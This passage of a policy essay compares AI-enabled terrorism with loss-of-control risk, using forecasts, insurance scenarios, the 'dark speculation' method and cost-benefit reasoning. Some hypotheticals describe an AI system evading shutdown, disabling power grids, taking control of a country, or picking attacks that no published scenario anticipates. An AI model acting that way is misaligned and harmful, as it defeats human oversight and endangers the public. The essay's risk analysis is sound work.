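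| The same epidemic if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% a year | 7.3% |
| Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, MIT panel | 21% over five years | 21% |
| Catastrophe from misalignment, MIT panel | About 17% over five years | About 17% |
| AI outside human control, security practitioners | 33% over ten years | 18% |

The last two rows nearly match, but they don't confirm each other, because the practitioners' question specified no level of harm.

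The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses it in reverse to convert forecasts for 2100 into annual risks, so a 30.1 percent chance over 77 years becomes about 0.46 percent a year. This simplifies modeling, but few people who worry about AI expect the danger in 2030 to equal the danger in 2090. The epidemic forecasts were for 2028 alone, and extending them to five years means assuming that the other four are equally dangerous.

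### Why the MIT figure is so much higher

The MIT panel's 21 percent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is about three times the higher epidemic figure and fourteen times the lower one. This seems odd, because the MIT threshold of a million deaths is ten times the threshold for the epidemic figures, which should make the probability lower.

The difference in scope could explain most of the gap, because the MIT category covers much more than epidemics and counts financial losses as well as deaths. If an epidemic had a 7.3 percent chance of happening and everything else in the category had an independent 15 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 21 percent. The two panels could therefore agree completely about epidemics and still give different estimates.

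The panels also had different members. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the median answer, while Saeri and colleagues report the mean, which a few very high answers can raise considerably.

The epidemic forecasts, however, cover any human-caused epidemic, including those in which AI plays no part, while the MIT panel considered only risks from AI. Excluding epidemics that don't involve AI would widen the gap rather than narrowing it. Asking the MIT panel about epidemics alone would be the simplest way to find out how much of the gap comes from the difference in scope.

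### When a catastrophe ends the future

Some philosophers think expected deaths understate how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and human history might go on for a very long time. He believed most people would instead see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

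Toby Ord developed this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), which treats both extinction and unrecoverable collapse as the destruction of humanity's potential. To see how the argument affects a ranking, suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that another 800 billion will live later if humanity survives. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills 99 percent of people, after which humanity recovers, has an expected loss of about 0.8 billion lives. A 0.2 percent chance of extinction is fifty times smaller, but its expected loss is about twice as large, at 1.6 billion lives.

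Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values. If either catastrophe would destroy nearly all of humanity's future, the two are about equally bad, and unaligned AI is the greater risk because it is three times as likely. But Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is enough to eliminate the difference. Terrorists also account for only part of the 1 in 30.

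Not everyone accepts that people who will never exist can count as a loss. Someone who counts only the living would still consider extinction the worst possible disaster, but only about 1 percent worse than the war that kills 99 percent.

Counting future people also creates a problem with tiny probabilities. Suppose the future could hold 10 quadrillion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, which would be better than saving a million people for certain. Nobody can tell a probability that small apart from zero. Yet a government that reasoned this way would base every choice on such figures, and an advocate for either danger could win the argument by imagining a larger future. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument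 that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

The comparison applies to many individual policies, whose effect on the chance of extinction might be minute, but not to Ord's estimates themselves, because one in ten is not a tiny probability. One possible solution is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But if a danger could arise in 100,000 separate ways, each with a one-in-10-million chance, a government using that cutoff would ignore them all and overlook a total risk of about 1 percent.

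A government could also leave future generations out of the calculation. Extinction would still kill 8 billion people, so a 1 percent chance of it would mean 80 million expected deaths. That would justify very expensive policies, and loss of control would still rank high if it is more likely than AI-enabled terrorism to end in extinction.

### The price of an attack that never happened

Insurers can estimate the size of a disaster without a precedent by describing one in detail and calculating what it would cost. Every year since 2017, the US Treasury has described an imaginary terrorist attack and required the larger insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. The government shares the cost of very large attacks with insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after September 11.

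The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' projected losses for two scenarios. The losses are about $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark, New Jersey. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on the cloud services they support. Its losses are about $14.6 billion, almost nine-tenths of them from the cyberattack.

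The Treasury estimates what an attack would cost if it happened but not how likely it is, so these figures can't be compared with the epidemic forecasts or used alone to rank one danger above another.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose the same exercise for catastrophes involving AI. They point out that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, but argue that a bioweapon or a huge cyberattack would cause the kinds of damage insurers already know how to assess, whether or not AI was involved.

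This answer works better for terrorism than for loss of control. In the Ashburn scenario, the Treasury told insurers to assume that cloud service would return within a week. If nobody could shut down the AI system responsible, insurers would have no end date to assume and would not know when to stop adding up the claims.

### Dark speculation, step by step

To rank the dangers, a government would need probabilities as well as costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a way to estimate both. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure is meant to move events out of the last group before they happen. It has six steps:

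1. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has never occurred.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

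In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from each kind of event is its frequency multiplied by the average loss per event. The agency adds these expected losses together, as in this example with invented figures.

| Event | Frequency per year | Average cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack using AI, which has happened before | 0.5 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
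| Nerve agent attack planned with AI, which people have only imagined | 0.002 | $50 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI system that disables power grids and evades shutdown, which people have only imagined | 0.001 | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

The total expected loss is $4.1 billion a year, but an analyst who looked only at past events would report $2 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance, π, that this analyst would think of an imagined event anyway. If λ is the event's frequency and ξ its average cost, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. If π is 25 percent, the average shortfall for the two imagined events would be about $1.6 billion a year.

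The $4.1 billion includes nothing for events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and forget this.

The stories can be useful even if the figures are poor. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. The AI company might have noticed the request, and the police might then have watched the laboratories that could make the poison. Writing the story reveals these opportunities to stop the attack, and a government can act on them without knowing whether the chance of the attack is 0.2 or 0.02 percent.

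Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another, the underwriters, to estimate the losses. If a writer produces a terrifying story about the end of the world, the underwriters can reply that it is almost impossible. The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If both groups are too anxious, the estimated loss can be high enough to make a regulator wrongly ban or delay a technology.

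The larger weakness is that nobody can check an estimate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In the model, underwriters' errors in estimating costs average out to zero, so they make the result less certain but not systematically too high or too low. That assumption is hard to defend for loss of control, where all the underwriters may rely on the same few arguments. Publishing the stories could also help an opponent, since a misaligned AI system might choose a kind of attack that no story describes. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret.

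### What money leaves out

Insured losses leave out some of the harm people suffer. The Treasury's exercise usually omits liability claims, which made up an estimated 12 percent of the losses from September 11. In an earlier scenario, where a car bomb spread radioactive material across Atlanta, insurers could assume they would pay only medical expenses for injured workers. The totals also exclude people without insurance, so an epidemic that killed a million people in poor countries could look smaller than an attack on a few buildings in Virginia.

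Political losses can be even harder to price. If an AI system took control of a country without destroying any buildings, property insurers might owe very little, even though its people would have lost their freedom.

Putting a price on each death would fix part of this. At $10 million per life, 3 million deaths would cost $30 trillion and extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. The second figure is several hundred times the world's yearly economic output, and nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It only restates the number of deaths in dollars, so it doesn't settle whether extinction is worse in kind.

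The dark speculation model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. This rules out infinitely bad outcomes in advance, so that a single story about one can't dominate the total. Carpenter and colleagues also assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many governments would pay more to avoid the first, since they could recover from the second. Accounting for that preference would give more weight to whichever danger had the worse extreme outcomes.

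### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Comparing the two risks requires estimating their probabilities as well as their harms. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the available probabilities of extinction from AI are little more than guesses and should not guide public policy.

A forecaster could try to justify such a probability from past cases, as car insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

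A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how impacts become rarer as their size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

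A good record on other questions is weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy on catastrophic risks than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. We would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure of telling from their scores which forecaster was better.

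They suspect that most of the errors make the risk look too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Also, under one scoring rule, forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens, so a nervous forecaster has a reason to guess high. The second point is weak for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

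Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a democracy, a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. They think a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough. They oppose restricting AI development on the basis of these estimates, and favor policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander wanted policies that would do more good than harm whether the risk turned out to be high or low.

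Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A government that doesn't restrict AI companies is also relying on an estimate of that risk, even if it never states one.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities is useful even for long-run or unique events. Numerical forecasts about AI progress also let us see who is usually right, which is much harder if everyone says only that a danger is "serious". This is a good reason to collect forecasts about the next few years, but skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

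It may also be possible to tie the estimates more closely to evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into quantities and matches each with a measure of what AI models can do. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if models scored higher on its matching measure. When a new model appears, its test results can be used to update the risk estimate without asking the experts again. The result still depends on the experts' judgment, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes checking such estimates against reality as an unresolved challenge.

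The objection is stronger for loss of control than for terrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence can change many minds about extinction from AI. But forecasters' estimates of the epidemic risk moved into a notably narrower range after the Forecasting Research Institute showed them the results of the laboratory trial with novices and one another's forecasts. They could still all be wrong, but they were responding to an experiment on one of the steps in an attack. But estimates of extinction from an engineered pathogen are about as hard to check as estimates of extinction from an AI takeover.

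### What an extra $10 million buys

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it. A forecaster who was sure they would succeed would put the chance of an impact near zero, but canceling the mission for that reason would be absurd. A government needs to know how much its actions would change the risk, and a single probability of disaster doesn't show that.

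One alternative is to compare what an extra unit of effort would achieve against each danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that terrorists using AI would kill 10,000 people in an average year and loss of control would kill 30,000. A government has $40 million a year to spend on screening orders of synthetic genetic material, which would hinder terrorists, or on monitoring AI agents, which would make loss of control less likely. The table shows how many deaths each additional $10 million would prevent per year.

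| Additional spending | Screening genetic orders | Monitoring AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Second $10 million | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Third $10 million | 700 | 1,200 |
| Fourth $10 million | 300 | 800 |

Additional spending brings smaller benefits because the government pays for the most effective work first. Spending everything on the larger danger, loss of control, would prevent 5,600 deaths. ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, advises putting in effort in proportion to expected harm. Following that advice would mean spending $10 million on screening and $30 million on monitoring, which would prevent 7,800 deaths.

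The government's best plan is to give each $10 million to whichever program would prevent more deaths with it. The first goes to screening (preventing 3,000 deaths), the next two to monitoring (2,000 and 1,600) and the last to screening (1,500). Together the programs prevent 8,100 deaths, and each gets $20 million even though one danger is three times as large as the other.

Size still matters in this calculation, because the deaths a program prevents depend on how many there would otherwise be. If the figures for monitoring were three times too high, the best plan would be $30 million for screening and $10 million for monitoring. If they were three times too low, the two amounts would be swapped. But the government would fund both programs in either case, so it could start work on both before deciding which danger is greater.

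Few real figures exist for such a table. In one scenario from the 2025 biorisk study, safeguards lowered the experts' forecast of the yearly epidemic risk by 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would prevent at least 850 deaths in an average year. The closest figure for loss of control is the MIT panel's 8-point drop for misalignment, which can't be converted into deaths. Neither study estimated what the measures would cost.

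A government without good probability estimates can instead calculate how large a risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. RAND, an American research organization, applied this kind of cost-benefit logic to AI in an October 2025 report. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the government values each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, so the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Since the measure halves the risk, the risk without it must be at least 0.02 percent a year.

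The experts' baseline of 0.3 percent is fifteen times that level. But in the institute's follow-up study, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or lower, and by their estimates the measure would not be worth the money. The others could disagree about the risk by a factor of ten and still support the measure.

The same arithmetic works for a program to keep AI under control, but the government would have to know that the program would halve the risk. Researchers can test whether screening catches suspicious orders by placing some themselves. It is much harder to test whether monitoring would stop an AI system more capable than any that exists today, so for loss of control the government would have to guess the program's effect instead of the size of the danger.
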